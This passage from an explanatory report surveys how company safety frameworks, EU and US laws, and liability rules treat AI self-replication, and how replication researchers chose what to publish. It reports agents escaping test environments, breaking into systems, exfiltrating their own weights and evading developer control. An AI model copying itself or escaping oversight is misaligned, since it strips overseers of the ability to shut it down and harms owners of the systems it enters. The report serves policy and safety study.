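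That proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The announcement names AI that improves itself as the main danger and doesn't mention AI that copies itself, but a population of copies that nobody could shut down would break the first guardrail.

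The compact has no agreed text yet, so it binds nobody either. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mentioned in the same announcement, might have a more immediate effect. If it passes, it would bring data centres under stricter security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours. A data centre that found an AI worm on its servers would probably have to report it.

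### Why Anthropic dropped its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the abilities that would trigger the ASL-3 safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which required more testing and faster preparation but not automatically stricter safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication at the level it had first considered did not require ASL-3.

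Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The company saw this as a step towards systems that might earn money and use it to "run copies of themselves in large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", the same idea as METR's rogue population. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for further risks.

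Anthropic dropped the checkpoint when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, which Anthropic still listed as the latest on 2 December, has four thresholds, none of which is about replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns untrustworthy AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the rewrite that were not specific to replication. It said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic added that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that described protecting weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".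 The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The change matters less than it seems to, because the safeguards that replication would once have triggered are already in place. Anthropic had already switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons. The new policy also covers some of the same risks under other names. An agent that secretly started copies of itself inside the company might fall under the threshold for high-stakes settings, which covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misaligned models and the security of weights.

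Anthropic no longer has a threshold at which evidence of replication alone would oblige it to act. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects to the wider retreat from firm promises, and quotes an earlier account of such policies in which developers would delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delay mainly when it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or when all its main competitors have stronger protections than it does. It says it might pause in other cases too.

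### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. "Tracked Categories", such as cybersecurity, have thresholds that a model can't pass without stronger safeguards. "Research Categories", introduced in April 2025, cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a Research Category, so this ability no longer delays a model's release, as Air and colleagues point out.

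The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger must meet for OpenAI to track it: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Severity is the hardest criterion for self-replication to meet. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a copy that merely runs on someone's server doesn't cause harm on that scale. The harm would come from what the copies did next, such as attacking a hospital, and another category might already cover that.

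The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects this reasoning. It argues that replication should be tracked at the top level and that a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, above all for AI systems that act on their own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the Research Categories a good addition but warns that models might undermine their safeguards without anyone noticing.

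The 2026 experiments have strengthened the critics' case. Palisade's tests measured replication from the break-in to the working copy, so OpenAI can no longer easily call it implausible or unmeasurable. Replication is also hard to reverse, since a developer can't recall copies on other people's machines. Nothing published so far shows that copying alone would cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind, but a rule that required such proof would take effect only after the copies had spread.

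OpenAI may still change its mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way, but the company was still using the old one on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The extra safeguards required at this level should also make it harder to use Astra as a worm, because a worm has to break into a system before it can copy anything.

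### Google DeepMind and Shanghai

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the clearest replication threshold of the three. A model would reach it by acquiring resources on its own and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company removed this threshold in February 2025. The September 2025 version focuses more on whether a model might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut it down. This would cover a model that copied itself to avoid shutdown, but perhaps not one that copied itself because a user told it to.

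Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, tests for self-replication separately. The framework it published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. In the laboratory's first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed a yellow line for self-replication or deception. If replication has its own score, outsiders can see it rise, whereas they may miss the change in a broad judgement about loss of control.

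Unlike laws, all four frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own at any time. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further than its policy or differ from it.

### What binding law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the companies' voluntary policies helped inspire these laws. China's main binding rules for generative AI instead regulate services offered to the public.

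| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk |
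| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | No exemption, but the duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No general exemption |
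| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies offering generative AI services to the public in China | Keep content and training data lawful; some services need a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Cover whoever runs the public service |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, includes risks "from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" in its list of possible systemic risks. A recital creates no duty by itself, but it helps regulators and courts interpret the articles that do.

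The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, and mentions self-replication as one way control might be lost. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. The code clearly influenced OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same four risk areas and sets out levels of risk for each. OpenAI therefore has to consider loss of control under this framework, even though replication is no longer a tracked category in its other framework.

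Suppose an unreleased model copied its weights from its developer's servers to a rented one, and the developer deleted the copy before it hurt anyone. The European code requires signatories to report a serious security breach within five days, and expressly includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights. California's law counts stolen or exfiltrated weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The developer might still have to report the case in California if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but might not if the model had simply found an unsecured route out of the developer's servers.

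SB 53 covers the risk from agents inside AI companies better. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments.

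These laws have a large gap because their coverage depends on how much computation was used to train a model. At an estimated six operations per weight for each token, a model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion tokens of training to reach the EU's threshold and about 620 trillion to reach California's. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself through three computers in a row in Palisade's experiment, may well be below the first threshold and is almost certainly below the second. The Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk, but this isn't automatic.

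Thresholds of this kind are a poor guide to self-replication, because small models have the advantage of fitting on more machines. They made sense when only very large models seemed dangerous, and they do spare small developers a lot of paperwork. The law covers few of the people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

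China's 2023 measures don't mention self-replication. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to seize control from people. But the framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

### Investigations and bills

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and the first test of that power may concern escaped agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the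 law would be weakest during development, when a developer may know least about what its model can do.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release would be most useful for open-weight models, because objecting after release is too late.

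### Who is responsible for a copy with no operator?

All these rules are written for models that a company controls. Air and colleagues warn of a growing population of agents that "no one owns and no one can easily shut down". A court can't fine or imprison a program, so it has to find a person or company whose earlier actions led to the harm.

Prosecution is easiest when somebody released the copies on purpose. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Robert Morris was convicted, prohibits deliberately accessing computers without authorisation. Morris argued that he hadn't meant to cause damage, but the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to gain unauthorised access. So someone who launches an AI worm would have trouble defending themselves by saying it spread further than they planned. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers people who are reckless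 about whether their unauthorised acts will damage a computer or interfere with its operation.

Holding someone responsible is much harder when nobody intended the copying. Suppose the travel company had asked its agent only to answer email, but the agent broke into a stranger's server and installed a copy of itself there. Because no employee intended the break-in, there may have been no crime. The server's owner could sue the company for negligence, but would have to show that it had been careless, perhaps by giving the agent permissions it didn't need. The company might blame the model's developer, who might blame whoever wrote the harness. If several companies were running identical agents, the owner might not even be able to prove whose agent made the copy.

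The company's position would be worse if it discovered the copy, switched off its own agent and told nobody, because it could then hardly claim that later damage was unforeseeable.

With an open-weight model, the developer may be the only identifiable party. The model's licence probably disclaims liability, as Apache 2.0 does, but a victim who never used the model hasn't agreed to the licence. The victim would still have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless, and that the harm was the developer's fault even though a stranger had modified the model and released it.

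The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will help some victims because it treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data if they show that the product was defective, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive protects individuals rather than businesses, and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The owner of an infected television box might have a claim against its maker for leaving it unprotected, but not against the volunteers who wrote the worm's harness for an innocent purpose. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would help the owner of the server.

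Computer-misuse law also doesn't cover copying that involves no break-in. An agent that runs an open-weight model, rents a server with its user's money and installs a copy there may not have accessed anything without permission. If the user then forgets about the copy, it has no active operator, though the account is still in the user's name. Copying a closed model's weights would probably infringe the developer's rights, and renting the server with a stolen card would be fraud. The law can punish the people behind most of the harm a copy might do, but it seldom treats making the copy as the offence.

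### What should researchers publish?

Laws on frontier models don't cover most replication research either. Palisade and the Toronto group used models that others had trained and attacked only their own machines, so they could largely decide how much to reveal, and they made nearly opposite choices.

Palisade published its experimental set-up, including the instructions it gave the agents, along with records of its runs. It doesn't argue for this at length in the paper, but there is a reasonable case for it. Other researchers can repeat the tests, look for mistakes and see how much help the agents had, which is valuable because results in this field depend so much on what the researchers did themselves. The added danger was also fairly small, because the models and the harnesses for the open-weight agents were already public. Air and colleagues had not tuned the harnesses for the task, and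 each target had one simple flaw.

Guan and colleagues had more reason to be careful because their harness made a small model far more effective than earlier studies had suggested, and publishing it could have given criminals the harness they lacked. They withheld the structure of the agent's reasoning, its tools and other details, and kept the code and experimental data within the research team. They also sought advice from several university offices and told the Canadian government about the threat before they released the paper.

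They kept some details secret, but they plan to publish the test network so that others can try out defences on it, and to document how they contained the worm. For each detail, they weighed how much it would help other researchers understand the threat against how much it would help someone build malware. They argue that people need solid evidence to prepare for such worms, and that a warning without it would be easy to dismiss.

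Withholding the code also makes the result harder to check. The planned access for vetted researchers would solve much of this problem if the vetting is quick and researchers who doubt the result can get access too. The arrangement also has to prevent leaks, since a leaked worm would be as hard to recall as a leaked model.

The difference between the two projects suggests that researchers should decide item by item what to publish, rather than always publishing or always withholding everything. They can usually share the targets, the scoring and the full counts of successes and failures, which help others judge the result and are of little use to an attacker. They should be most careful with whatever made the agent succeed where earlier ones had failed. Guan and colleagues want the research community to agree on standards for this kind of work, including safe places to run the tests. Until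 it does, each team will decide for itself what to publish, so the least cautious team will determine what becomes public.
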